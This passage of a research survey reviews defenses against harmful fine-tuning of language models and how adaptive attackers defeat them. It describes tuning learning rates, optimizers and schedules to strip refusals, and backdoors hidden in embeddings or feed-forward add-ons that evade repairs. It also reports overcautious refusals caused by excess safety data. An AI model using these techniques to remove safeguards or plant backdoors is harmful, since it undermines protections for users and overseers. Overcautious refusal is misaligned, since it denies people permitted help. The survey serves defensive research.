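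PATCHER reduced the success rate of the 1,000-example attack on Qwen2.5 1.5B from 56.0% to 18.2% on AdvBench. On Llama 3 8B, it reduced the rate from 90.7% to 56.4%, so the model still answered more than half the requests. PATCHER protected Qwen less against harmful examples from Toxic-DPO, a dataset the defender hadn't used, lowering the rate only from 76.1% to 71.4%. It took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times when the attack and defense ran in parallel on separate GPUs. Refreshing the attack vector every 200 steps instead of every 1,000 lowered the success rate on AdvBench from 18.2% to 8.8% but required more computation.

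PATCHER's measured advantage over ordinary safety training depends on the judge. Averaged over three sets of requests, Qwen3-Max, the main judge, put the attack success rate at 51.1% for ordinary training and 20.9% for PATCHER. Four other judges scored the same attack at between 13.5% and 21.6% for ordinary training and between 10.2% and 16.9% for PATCHER. PATCHER had the lower rate under every judge, but the gap was only 3 to 6 percentage points under these four, compared with 30 under Qwen3-Max.

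They also tested attackers who knew about the defense and changed their methods. The table gives average attack success rates on the same three sets of requests, as judged by Qwen3-Max.

| Change to the attack | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| Harmful examples placed last | 44.5% | 30.8% |
| Everyday instructions instead of mathematics | 48.8% | 42.8% |
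| Different optimizer (worst case for PATCHER) | 55.7% | 44.9% |
| Higher learning rate (worst case for PATCHER) | 79.9% | 64.4% |
| Preference training first | 46.8% | 44.6% |

Most of these changes at least doubled the attack success rate against PATCHER, and preference training removed nearly all of its advantage. In a second version of the preference attack, PATCHER did slightly worse than ordinary training. The researchers traced this to the refusals. PATCHER's error on safe answers stayed low under ordinary harmful fine-tuning, but the probability of those answers dropped sharply after about 500 steps of preference training. They suggest simulating attackers with several training objectives, learning rates and optimizers. None of their tests edited the weights directly, as abliteration does.

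## Keeping safety intact while training on customer data, 2023 to 2026

A provider of hosted fine-tuning runs the training itself, so it has options that the publisher of an open-weight model lacks. It can add its own examples to the customer's data, change the loss, alter each weight update before applying it, and choose the system prompt for the finished model. It also has the original model, so it can check at any point how far the customer's version has changed from the original.

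This protection adds overhead to every fine-tuning job, whereas an alignment-stage defense such as Booster adds it only once. Constraining the model can also make it worse at the customer's task. The provider doesn't know how much of the uploaded data is harmful, even after screening it.

### Adding safety examples

The simplest defense during fine-tuning is to mix refusals into the customer's data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured how many are needed. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a Meta model with no safety training, on 20,000 everyday Alpaca instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. To make the safety examples, they took human-written questions meant to provoke harmful answers and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite them as instructions and draft safe replies.

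Without safety examples in the training data, 44 of the first 50 answers to malicious instructions were unsafe. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples, about 3% to 5% of the data, made the answers much less harmful and changed scores on three general tests by less than one point. Models trained to refuse harmful questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained to refuse harmful instructions.

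Too many safety examples made the model overcautious. Bianchi and colleagues tested it on 50 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. After the model was trained with 2,000 safety examples, more than half of its answers were overcautious.

The 3% figure comes from teaching refusals to a model that had none, using data with almost nothing harmful in it, so it doesn't show that refusals survive an attack. In the 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model still fulfilled 23% of harmful requests after training on equal numbers of refusals and harmful examples.

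Safety examples also protect mainly against requests that resemble them. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2-Chat 7B on school mathematics along with 2,483 safety examples, and the model then refused nearly all direct harmful requests. They also wrote 100 requests that begin like a mathematics problem and end by asking for something harmful. The original model fulfilled 4 of these, the model trained only on mathematics fulfilled 22, and the model trained on both mathematics and safety examples still fulfilled 14.

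### Changing the prompt between training and use

Lyu and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs no extra data. They left the safety prompt out of fine-tuning and restored it afterwards. A safety prompt is a system prompt that tells the model to behave safely, and many developers put one in front of every request. The usual advice is to fine-tune with the same prompt, because a mismatch between training and use tends to lower accuracy.

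Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B on mathematics and tested it on 400 direct harmful requests. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 18.1% with the safety prompt in both training and use, but only to 1.1% with the prompt only in use. Accuracy on the mathematics problems was 30.0% with the prompt only in use, compared with 33.5% when training and use had the same prompt. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, leaving the safety prompt out of training cut the attack success rate from 27.0% to 4.5% and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Stopping the training early gave a worse balance between safety and accuracy.

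Lyu and colleagues say they don't understand well why this works. Training with the safety prompt may teach the model to associate the prompt with ordinary compliant answers, while training without it may leave the prompt's earlier effect in place. The method depends on the provider controlling the system prompt, because customers who can replace it can remove the protection. Lyu and colleagues designed the method for honest customers and assumed that the data contains nothing harmful.

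### Alternating between two datasets

In *Lisa*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) alternated between training on the provider's safety data and on the customer's data, each for a set number of steps. Splitting the steps equally reduced the harmful score of a Llama 2 7B model from 51.6% to 46.0%, but half of the computing then went to the safety data. With only 10% of the steps on safety data, the score was 48.4%. Huang and colleagues found that the weights changed a lot during each phase, so each phase partly undid the other.

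Their solution was to penalize that movement. In the two phases, training minimizes

Safety phase: f(w) + (ρ/2) ‖w − w_c‖²

Customer phase: h(w) + (ρ/2) ‖w − w_s‖²

Here w is the weights, f is the error on the safety data and h is the error on the customer's data. w_c and w_s are the weights at the end of the most recent customer phase and safety phase, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the distance is squared, doubling it makes the penalty four times as large.

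Huang and colleagues tested this on 5,000 examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest for sentiment labeling. With 10% of the steps on safety data, the penalty lowered the harmful score to 40.2% and hardly changed accuracy on the sentiment task. The score stayed high partly because the model's original safety training was weak; it scored 34.6% even after fine-tuning on clean data. Accuracy fell more on mathematics, from 22.1% to 17.9%, while Lisa lowered the harmful score from 52.3% to 36.8%.

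Most of Lisa's protection came from the penalty. When Huang and colleagues kept it but dropped the safety phases, the average harmful score was 32.5%, lower than Lisa's 39.6%. But accuracy on the customer's task fell from 94.8% to 87.0%, because the penalty then kept the model close to its starting point throughout training.

Lisa took 8% longer than ordinary fine-tuning in these tests, which used LoRA. It has to store an extra copy of every weight it trains, so the overhead is higher when the provider trains the whole model. When Liu and colleagues trained all of Llama 3 8B, Lisa more than doubled the training time and needed 51 GB more memory.

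### Holding the first tokens in place

The finding that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens suggests protecting those tokens. In their 2024 paper on shallow safety alignment, Qi and colleagues replaced the usual fine-tuning loss with

L(θ) = −Σₜ (2/βₜ) log σ(βₜ log(π_θ(yₜ) / π₀(yₜ)))

π_θ(yₜ) is the probability that the model in training gives to the token at position t, given the prompt and the tokens before it. π₀(yₜ) is the probability that the original model gives to the same token. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and βₜ sets how strict the constraint is at position t.

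The effect is easier to see in the gradient. Each token has its ordinary gradient, multiplied by

wₜ = 2 / (1 + rₜ^βₜ)

where rₜ = π_θ(yₜ)/π₀(yₜ) measures how much more probable the token has become. At the start of training r is 1, so w is 1 and training proceeds as usual. Suppose that a token then becomes ten times as probable as it was originally. With β = 2, its weight falls to 2/101, or about 0.02, and the token almost stops affecting the model. With β = 0.1, the weight is still 0.89. Qi and colleagues used β = 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Training can therefore change the body of an answer freely but can change its opening only a little.

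Training Llama 2-Chat 7B on 100 harmful pairs, with no harmless data, produced an attack success rate of 88.9% with ordinary fine-tuning and 4.6% with the constraint. For conversations that teach the model an obedient identity, the rates were 79.5% and 8.1%. The constraint also limited accidental damage, since training on dialogue summaries raised the rate to 23.4% without it and 3.2% with it. The summaries were nearly as good as with ordinary fine-tuning, but accuracy on mathematics fell from 41.7% to 37.4%. Gemma 7B lost no accuracy on mathematics.

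The method did much worse when Liu and colleagues tested it on Llama 3 8B with short-answer tasks, using data that was 10% harmful. Accuracy on sentiment labels fell from 94.5% to 87.8%, and the harmful score fell only from 34.2% to 29.3%. A sentiment label is only a token or two long, so the strict part of the constraint probably covered the customer's whole answer. The summaries, queries and worked solutions in Qi's tests were much longer.

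*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) chooses the protected tokens by identity rather than position. It compares how a safety-trained Qwen2.5 7B and its pretrained version answer harmful questions, and selects the 50 vocabulary tokens whose probabilities differ most.

### Removing the conflicting part of an update

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, changed the weight updates directly. At each step, their method SafeGrad calculates one gradient on the customer's data, g_user, and one on the provider's safety data, g_align. If the two point partly against each other, so that their product is negative, it removes the conflicting part:

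g′ = g_user − (⟨g_user, g_align⟩ / ‖g_align‖²) g_align

It then adds the safety gradient, so the final update is g′ + ρ g_align, where ρ is normally 1.

Suppose a model has only two weights, with g_user = (3, −5) and g_align = (1, 1). Their dot product is 3 − 5 = −2, so they conflict. The squared length of g_align is 2, so the formula subtracts −1 × (1, 1), which gives g′ = (4, −4). The dot product of g′ and g_align is 0, so a small step along g′ has almost no effect on the safety loss. Adding the safety gradient gives (5, −3). The table shows approximately how one step of size 0.01 changes the two losses.

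| Update | Change in customer's loss | Change in safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, (3, −5) | −0.34 | +0.02 |
| Conflict removed, (4, −4) | −0.32 | 0 |
| Safety gradient added, (5, −3) | −0.30 | −0.02 |

Training still makes 88% of its original progress on the customer's task. The gradients usually conflict less in a real model than in this example, where their cosine similarity is −0.24. Yi and colleagues measured 0.02 on clean data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful, and −0.16 when all of it was.

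SafeGrad also has an unusual safety loss. On 100 safety examples, it penalizes any difference between the model's predicted probabilities and the original model's, for every possible token, instead of training toward a fixed refusal. The model therefore learns to keep its original answers and the probabilities it assigned to them.

Zhang and colleagues use a related method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), which needs only one safety example. For each weight matrix, SPF finds the strongest directions in the safety gradient and removes the customer's update along them whenever the two gradients conflict. Ten directions are enough because safety gradients are concentrated in a few directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top ten account for 85% of the safety gradient's squared size, compared with 45% for mathematics and 35% for code. Removing 100 or more directions noticeably reduced accuracy on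 mathematics.

After five epochs on 100 harmful pairs, the attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B was 1.9% with SPF and 95.5% without it. Mistral 7B with SPF ended at 24.0%, almost the same as before fine-tuning, so SPF preserved the model's existing level of safety but did not improve it. SPF lowered scores on the customers' mathematics and code tasks by at most half a point. Training took 1.61 hours with SPF, compared with 1.26 for ordinary fine-tuning.

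*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* predicts that curvature will defeat such methods over long training. Zhang and colleagues put a limit on this effect. They show that one projected update can raise the safety loss by at most

(L_s η² / 2) ‖g‖²

where L_s limits how sharply the safety loss curves, η is the learning rate and g is the projected gradient. Halving the learning rate cuts this limit to a quarter, so even with twice as many steps the total is about half as large. The bound assumes that the estimated safety direction is accurate at every step.

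Yi and colleagues found no conflict on clean data, while Zhang and colleagues found mostly negative similarity on ordinary mathematics and code. If Yi's finding held generally, projection would not help honest customers, and accidental damage to safety would need another explanation. The groups used different models and tasks, so both may be right about what they measured.

### Surgery and attention sinks

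Surgery, the method by Liu and colleagues, works on the attention heads that direct much of their attention to one token, called the sink. For each head h, the software measures how much attention the other tokens pay to the sink on harmful answers, and subtracts the same quantity measured on refusals. It calls the difference the sink divergence, d_h, and adds a penalty to the customer's loss:

L(w) = f(w) + λ × mean of max(0, d_h) over all heads

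f(w) is the ordinary loss on the customer's data. A head that scores 0.5 on harmful answers and 0.3 on refusals adds 0.2 to the sum, while one that scores 0.4 and 0.6 adds nothing. The penalty pushes heads to attend to the sink less on harmful answers than on refusals. To calculate the penalty, the provider needs a set of harmful answers, which the other methods in this section don't require.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest mathematics. The Surgery defense reduced the harmful score from 27.6% to 8.9% and slightly improved accuracy on the mathematics, but increased training time from 0.19 to 0.24 hours. It also reduced the harmful score by about 18 to 19 percentage points on two sets of requests from outside the training collection.

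These gains are convincing even though the evidence about what the heads do is contradictory, because a penalty can work for reasons its designers did not intend. However, Surgery is sensitive to its settings. Raising λ from 300 to 500 made little difference to Llama but doubled the harmful score of Qwen2.5 14B. At ten times the normal learning rate, Surgery's harmful score rose to 23.3% and its mathematics accuracy fell to 6.2%. Most other methods also failed to learn the task at that rate, though AsFT, which limits how far the weights move from the safety-trained model, reached 71.7% accuracy.

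### Data that teaches a bad character

All of these methods protect refusals, so they may not stop emergent misalignment. Two techniques from 2025 address this by changing the conditions under which the model learns from the data.

*Persona Vectors* (2025) describes preventive steering, which uses a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to an unwanted trait, such as malice. The provider adds this direction to the activations during fine-tuning and stops when training ends. Because the added direction already produces the trait, fitting the bad data requires less change to the weights toward that trait. Steering away from the trait after training is an alternative, but it tends to reduce the model's general ability more.

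In inoculation prompting, the provider adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behavior, then removes it when the model goes into use. The instruction can account for the bad answers, so training puts less pressure on the model to give them unprompted. This resembles a control experiment by Betley and colleagues in which the user asked for flawed code for a security class.

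Inoculation prompting is almost the reverse of Lyu's method, which leaves out a good instruction during training and restores it when the model is used. Both methods depend on the model linking what it learns to the prompt used in training. That link is also a weakness, because a user's prompt may resemble the training prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, a model that passed the standard tests misbehaved again when given a system prompt about coding. The provider also has to know which trait the data might teach, and customer data isn't labeled with that information.

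### When more of the data is harmful

Yi and colleagues compared several methods by fine-tuning Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model from 2025, on 1,000 sentiment examples, with 5% to 25% of them replaced by harmful ones. Each method that uses safety data had 100 safety examples. The last column gives accuracy on the sentiment task, averaged over five proportions of harmful examples.

| Method | Harmful score, 5% harmful | Harmful score, 25% harmful | Accuracy |
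|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 34.9% | 53.8% | 94.3% |
| Mixing in safety examples | 3.1% | 37.5% | 94.2% |
| Safety prompt only in use | 3.7% | 19.7% | 93.4% |
| Lisa | 13.1% | 44.5% | 94.1% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.2% | 93.7% |

Mixing in safety examples worked as well as any method when 5% of the data was harmful and safety examples outnumbered harmful ones two to one. Most of the protection disappeared at 25%, with five harmful examples for every two safety examples. Lisa, which also balances one dataset against another, failed in much the same way. The prompt change held up better, although Lyu and colleagues had designed it for clean data. SafeGrad's score hardly changed because it removes the conflict at each step, however large the conflict is.

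A fixed balance between safety and task performance is also a problem because the best balance varies by task. Zhang and colleagues found that a wide range of settings worked for code training, but only a narrow range worked for mathematics. Antibody avoids a fixed balance in another way, by giving less weight to examples the model is more likely to refuse than answer.

Longer training also weakens methods that rely on a balance. The table shows the attack success rate when Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on purely harmful data.

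| Method | After 5 epochs | After 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 95.5% | 100% |
| Mixing in safety examples | 25.4% | 64.7% |
| Lisa | 12.0% | 55.8% |
| A defense adapted from Qi's 2024 work | 4.6% | 26.4% |

The rate with SPF reportedly stayed near zero. A provider can limit the number of epochs, but customers with difficult tasks may need many.

The defenses rank differently from one laboratory to another. In tests by Liu and colleagues on Llama 3 8B, Lisa's harmful score rose only from 13.0% to 14.8% as the harmful share of the data went from 5% to 20%. With 10% harmful data, Lisa beat SafeGrad, 14.8% to 18.5%. On Gemma 2 9B, SafeGrad scored 9.5% and Lisa 32.2%, which was worse than no defense. Both of Lisa's bad results came from Gemma models, so the model, as well as the harmful share, may have contributed to its failure in Yi's comparison. SafeGrad was also by far the slowest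 method Liu and colleagues tested, taking 1.47 hours against 0.19 for ordinary fine-tuning.

Most of these experiments also make the defender's job easier than in practice. In the tests of Lisa, SafeGrad and Surgery, the harmful examples in the customer's data came from the same collection as the provider's safety data. Real attackers choose their own examples, and Lyu's disguised mathematics problems show how much protection can depend on a close match between the safety data and the attack. This objection applies less to SPF, because its one safety example is a general request to get around safety checks, and Zhang and colleagues took the harmful training data from elsewhere.

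## Repairing a model after fine-tuning, 2024 to 2026

A post-fine-tuning defense changes the finished model without altering the customer's training. The provider doesn't need to know which examples did the damage or whether anyone intended it. Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, argue that a provider can remove harmful parameters regardless of how training produced them. They chose this stage because earlier defenses weakened at higher learning rates or with more epochs, which some tasks require.

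Fine-tuning stores the new skill and the safety damage in the same weights, so repairing a model by moving those weights back toward the original can remove some of both. A provider could restore safety perfectly by discarding all of the customer's changes, but the new skill would be lost too.

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* objects that a provider may not know which examples caused the damage, how they altered the model, or whether someone will fine-tune it again. The first objection matters little because the main repair methods don't use those examples, but the other two are more serious.

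### Training the model to refuse again

The most obvious repair is more supervised safety training, in which the provider trains the customer's fine-tuned model on refusals. In the toy model of fine-tuning, each step changed the scores most when the model was nearly certain to give the opposite answer, so a model that now complies with almost every harmful request should relearn refusal in a few steps. Zhang and colleagues needed only one safety example to estimate the main safety direction during fine-tuning, which suggests that a repair afterwards might also need very few. OpenAI's researchers suppressed emergent misalignment with 200 benign examples.

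However, a small repair set may fix only the behavior it covers. The model in *Conditional misalignment* still misbehaved under a coding prompt after training on 10,000 good examples. In a harder test, part of their 2026 survey of security across the fine-tuning lifecycle, Li and colleagues planted a backdoor that made five small models comply with harmful requests that followed a Shakespearean quotation. They then trained each model on 50 refusals, which nearly removed the backdoor from one model and left it slightly stronger in the other four.

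### Adding back a safety vector

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, proposed a repair with no further training of the customer's model. Their method, RESTA, calculates a safety vector δ by subtracting the weights of an unsafe model from those of a safe one, and adds it to the customer's weights:

δ = θ_aligned − θ_unaligned

θ_repaired = θ_tuned + γ δ

The number γ sets the strength of the repair. Bhardwaj and colleagues made the unsafe model, θ_unaligned, by fine-tuning the safe model on 100 harmful questions and answers, much as the attacks of 2023 did. They didn't use the pretrained model because its difference from the safe model would reflect more than safety training, as the alignment direction in *AsFT* does.

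A model with two weights, a and b, can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose its accuracy on the customer's task is σ(a) and the share of harmful requests it refuses is σ(3 + 2b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The safe model has weights (0, 0), so it refuses 95.3% of harmful requests but has 50% accuracy on the task. The customer's training moves the weights to (2, −2), which raises accuracy to 88.1% and cuts refusals to 26.9%. Harmful training moves a copy of the safe model to (0.5, −2). Subtracting the copy's weights from the safe model's gives the safety vector, (−0.5, 2).

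| Strength γ | Repaired weights | Harmful requests refused | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, −2) | 26.9% | 88.1% |
| 0.5 | (1.75, −1) | 73.1% | 85.2% |
| 1 | (1.5, 0) | 95.3% | 81.8% |
| 1.5 | (1.25, 1) | 99.3% | 77.7% |

Adding the first half-unit of the vector recovers 46 points of refusals and lowers accuracy by about 3 points. The last half-unit adds 4 points of refusals and lowers accuracy by another 4. Accuracy falls only because harmful training also moved the first weight, so the vector includes a change unrelated to safety. A vector of (0, 2) would have restored the refusals without lowering accuracy.

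Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B with LoRA on five tasks: following instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, plus programming and mathematics. Fine-tuning raised the average share of unsafe answers to 550 harmful questions, as judged by GPT-4, from 2.2% to 33.6%. RESTA at strength γ = 0.5 lowered it to 13.2%, and no task score fell by more than 1.3 points. When they trained all the weights instead, RESTA reduced the share from 22.2% to 4.7%. They also varied γ for the model tuned on Chinese instructions. Up to γ = 1, its task score stayed close to the original value while safety returned to about the level of the untouched Llama 2.

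The 100 questions used to compute the safety vector came from the same set of 550, which favors the method. However, RESTA also reduced unsafe answers from 18.6% to 6.2% on average across three other sets of questions. It worked less well on a Chinese translation of the 550 questions. The models tuned with LoRA on Chinese or English instructions gave unsafe answers 55.1% of the time before the repair and 37.8% after it, compared with 15.3% for the original model. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested only one model and suggest trying the 70B version.

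### Projecting and merging weights

RESTA adds the same vector whatever the customer's training did. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, instead examine each layer's update, ΔW, and correct only the layers that have moved in a suspicious direction. For each layer they calculate

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

C = V (VᵀV)⁻¹ Vᵀ

and replace ΔW with CΔW if the cosine similarity between the two is below a threshold τ. V is usually the chat model's weights minus the pretrained model's, both of which many developers publish. Multiplying by C keeps only the part of an update that lies along the directions in which safety training changed the layer.

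Suppose V is a single column, (3, 4), and τ is 0.35. If a customer's update is (5, 0), the projection is (1.8, 2.4) and the similarity is 0.6, so the provider leaves the update alone. If the update is (4, −2), the projection is (0.48, 0.64) and the similarity is 0.18, so the provider replaces the update with the projection, which discards most of what that layer learned.

Hsu and colleagues also use a faster formula, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the overall size of V. It took 0.0086 seconds to calculate, compared with 2.17 seconds for the exact version, and gave slightly better results on both safety and usefulness. The method needs no safety examples or training, so a provider could feasibly check every customer's model.

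Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful pairs. The attack success rate, measured by searching for refusal phrases, was 45.5% without a defense and 8.8% after they projected seven layers, about 11% of the total. The summaries stayed nearly as good, and their overlap with reference summaries fell from 50.7% to 49.8%. The original model's overlap was 34%. Llama 3 8B needed projection in about 35% of its layers, which they attribute to its weaker safety training.

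Hsu and colleagues' other tests are less informative. After training on purely harmful data, they projected every layer, and the repaired Llama 2 scored almost the same as the original on safety and conversation, but deleting the customer's add-on would have done the same. In a test on about 50,000 Alpaca examples, Safe LoRA cut the attack success rate from 86.7% to 6.7%, while mixing safety examples into the data left it at 80%. However, they mixed in only ten safety examples, compared with the roughly 1,500 that Bianchi and colleagues' 3% would have required.

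Merging averages the weights of the customer's model with those of a safer one:

W_merged = (1 − α) W_tuned + α W_safe

Merging the fine-tuned model with the original shrinks all of the customer's changes. With a weight of α = 0.3 on the original, the customer keeps 70% of every change, whether it helped the task or harmed safety. *SafeMERGE* (2025) therefore merges only selected layers. *SafeMERGE* also reproduced RESTA by merging in the negated weights of a harmful add-on, but built the add-on from other data because the original dataset was unavailable. RESTA results from different laboratories may therefore be based on different safety vectors.

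A later method, *CSULoRA* (2026), divides each update into components according to how much they overlap with the directions of safety training, and shrinks them by the smallest amount its rule allows, which is gentler than replacing a whole layer's update. The paper reports much lower attack success rates with most of the task gains intact, but warns that the estimated safety directions are only a proxy and may be noisy, incomplete or mixed with other things the model learned. Safe LoRA has the same weakness, since it estimates those directions from the same pair of models.

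### Pruning harmful parameters

Antidote looks for the weights that produce harmful answers and sets them to zero. (A later method called AntiDote is unrelated.) The provider runs the tuned model on a set of harmful prompts and answers, and scores each weight with Wanda, an existing pruning technique:

score = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖

W_ij is the weight and ‖X_j‖ is the overall size of the inputs it multiplies across the dataset. A weight of 0.2 with inputs of size 10 scores 2, while a weight of 0.5 with inputs of size 1 scores 0.5. The provider then deletes the highest-scoring weights in one pass, which adds almost no computation to fine-tuning.

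According to Li and colleagues, Antidote greatly reduced harmful answers with little loss of accuracy in its original experiments, and the results held steady with a higher learning rate or more epochs. They also note that Antidote becomes less precise if the provider's harmful examples differ from the attacker's. A weight with a high score matters for harmful text, but it may matter for ordinary text too. Wei and colleagues had to exclude such weights when they searched for the weights responsible for refusals.

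### Whether a repair lasts

Nothing in these repairs makes a model harder to attack again. RESTA, Safe LoRA and merging all move the weights toward a safety-trained model, and a few steps of harmful training were enough to undo that model's refusals in the first attack. A repaired model should therefore be about as fragile as the original. This is an inference, because the main experiments on RESTA and Safe LoRA did not fine-tune the models again after repairing them. Li and colleagues argue that researchers still need a formal definition of persistence that covers successive attacks.

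For hosted services, this matters less, because the provider can repeat a cheap repair after every job. The publisher of an open-weight model can't.

### Damage that the repair does not reach

A repair can also fail on the first attempt if it changes the wrong part of the model. Li and colleagues tested this with EmbedX, an attack that hides a backdoor in the embedding layer, which converts each token into a list of numbers for the rest of the model to process. Before the repair, the backdoor made small models mislabel the sentiment or topic of every text that contained one of three trigger tokens.

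Safe LoRA changes only the LoRA adapter's weights, and Antidote prunes only the linear layers, so neither changes the embedding layer. Across six combinations of model and task, Safe LoRA removed the backdoor once, weakened it twice and left its success rate at or near 100% in the other three. The worst case was Qwen3 4B on news topics, where accuracy fell from 90% to 58% and the backdoor still worked 99.8% of the time. Antidote had almost no effect on the backdoor in the Llama models. It weakened the backdoor in Qwen on two tasks, but accuracy also fell, by 10.5 points on one of them, so pruning may simply have damaged the model.

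Unlike EmbedX, which changes labels, LoRATK affects refusals, and it exposed a similar weakness in Safe LoRA. The attacker trains a harmful add-on that changes only the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and merges it with an ordinary add-on that changes only the attention layers. Safe LoRA reduced the attack success rate by at most 4 percentage points, from starting rates between 90% and 96%. Li and colleagues think that safety training mainly changes the attention layers, so the difference between the chat and pretrained models gives little guidance for repairing other layers. That would fit Safe LoRA's original tests, which used add-ons that changed only attention layers.

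### Comparing defenses before, during and after fine-tuning

Most of the evidence on repair methods comes from the people who invented them. Li and colleagues tried to compare methods from all three stages under common conditions. They tested the pretrained versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, and in some tests also the chat versions of the two larger models. They ran everything on two consumer graphics cards. Most tests used the same two tasks, labeling sentiment and sorting news by topic. For each method, they kept the main settings from its original paper.

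The attack used to test defenses applied before fine-tuning was a direct weight edit that planted a backdoor, which these defenses were not designed to stop. In its most successful case, the edit worked 40% of the time on Llama 3.2 3B. Vaccine reduced this to 9.5%, RepNoise had no effect, and BackdoorAlign, which trains the model to refuse harmful requests when a secret prefix is present, reduced it to zero. Vaccine also lowered accuracy on the news task from 32.3% to 12.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing. On Llama 3.2 1B, Vaccine raised the attack's success rate on the sentiment task from 20.7% to 40.0%.

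Lisa and SaLoRA, two defenses applied during fine-tuning, both helped only a little against harmful data. Lisa lowered the harmful score of the Llama 3.2 3B chat model from 89.0% to 78.5%. SaLoRA, which keeps LoRA updates away from the directions that safety depends on, cut the attack success rate from 96% to 84% in a different test on the same model, with 5% harmful data. Lisa did not appear to reduce accuracy, but accuracy on the two-way sentiment task was only about 53% with or without it, so the models had barely learned the task.

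The table shows how often the Shakespeare backdoor worked before and after each of three repairs.

| Model | 50 refusals | Antidote | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 84% → 86% | 94% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96% → 100% | 64% → 98% | 74% → 62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, chat version | 82% → 88% | 84% → 44% | 80% → 70% |
| Qwen3 4B | 64% → 72% | 70% → 70% | 62% → 36% |
| Qwen3 4B, chat version | 56% → 6% | 4% → 6% | 8% → 0% |

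Safe LoRA was the most consistent, although the backdoor still worked most of the time in three of the five models. Antidote weakened the backdoor more than any other method on the Llama chat model but badly damaged the pretrained version. After pruning, that model failed to refuse 88% of harmful requests even without the trigger, up from 4%. The scoring only searched for refusal phrases, so some of those answers may have been nonsense.

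Attack success rates before repair vary so much between experiments that small differences mean little. The same attack on the Qwen chat model succeeded 56% of the time in one experiment and 4% and 8% in the others, and each figure comes from only 50 requests. Safe LoRA lowered the rate on that model from 8% to 0%, a difference of four answers.

Li and colleagues give overall scores to the three model families but do not rank the defenses. No family was best on every measure, and all three scored poorly on resistance to attacks that arrive after fine-tuning, such as tampered add-ons. The attacks also differ from stage to stage, so a provider can't use the results to choose between Lisa and Safe LoRA, for example. Li and colleagues report how much each defense reduces accuracy but give no figures for computing time or memory. They call for research on combining defenses from different stages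 but did not test any combinations.

The largest gap in Li and colleagues' study is that they tested Safe LoRA and Antidote only on backdoors. Most customers' models are more likely to suffer a general loss of refusals, and the main evidence on how well the two methods repair that still comes from their inventors. Li and colleagues recommend measuring how well a model refuses before choosing a repair, because pruning did the most harm to models that had little or no safety training to recover.

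## Defenses tested against attackers who adapt, December 2024 to 2026

The publisher of an open-weight model can't repair it after an attack, so the protection has to be in the weights at release. By late 2024, several groups had reported defenses that seemed to survive long attacks. Most of the evidence came from the defenses' inventors, who had chosen which attacks to test. An adaptive attacker knows the defense and looks for an attack they didn't test.

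### Repeating the original tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined two defenses, RepNoise and TAR, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. RepNoise pushes a model's activations on harmful questions toward noise. Its developers had reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR trains a model against simulated attacks. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, had claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps. Qi and colleagues attacked the developers' published models using only fine-tuning, the kind of attack both groups claimed to resist.

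The original RepNoise test had no randomness, because the training program presented the harmful examples in the same order every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama 2-Chat 7B. The published result fell within the range of the new runs, so RepNoise's developers had reported it correctly, but a single run could not show how much the results varied.

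The main version of TAR tries to remove knowledge that could help someone make weapons. Its developers measured this with WMDP, a multiple-choice exam on hazardous subjects. Llama 3 8B normally answers about 70% of the biology questions correctly, and the TAR version answered about 25% correctly, the same as guessing. The developers had reported that two fine-tuning attacks failed completely and that a third restored the score to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each of the three attacks five times, the best run of each raised the score above 60%.

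Attackers can repeat an attack and keep the best result, so the average run matters less to them than it does to a researcher. If one run succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of k independent runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If a defense holds in 70% of independent fine-tuning runs (q = 0.3), an attacker who tries five times has an 83% chance of breaking it at least once.

The defenses had weaknesses besides their sensitivity to random seeds. When Qi and colleagues replaced the inventors' training program with a widely used public one and kept the same settings, the attacks on both defenses became more reliable. In the failed attacks on TAR, the first few updates produced extremely large gradients, which probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. With a different learning-rate schedule, the attack avoided this instability and consistently recovered most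 of the lost accuracy. TAR's protection therefore seems to have depended partly on the attacker's choice of schedule.

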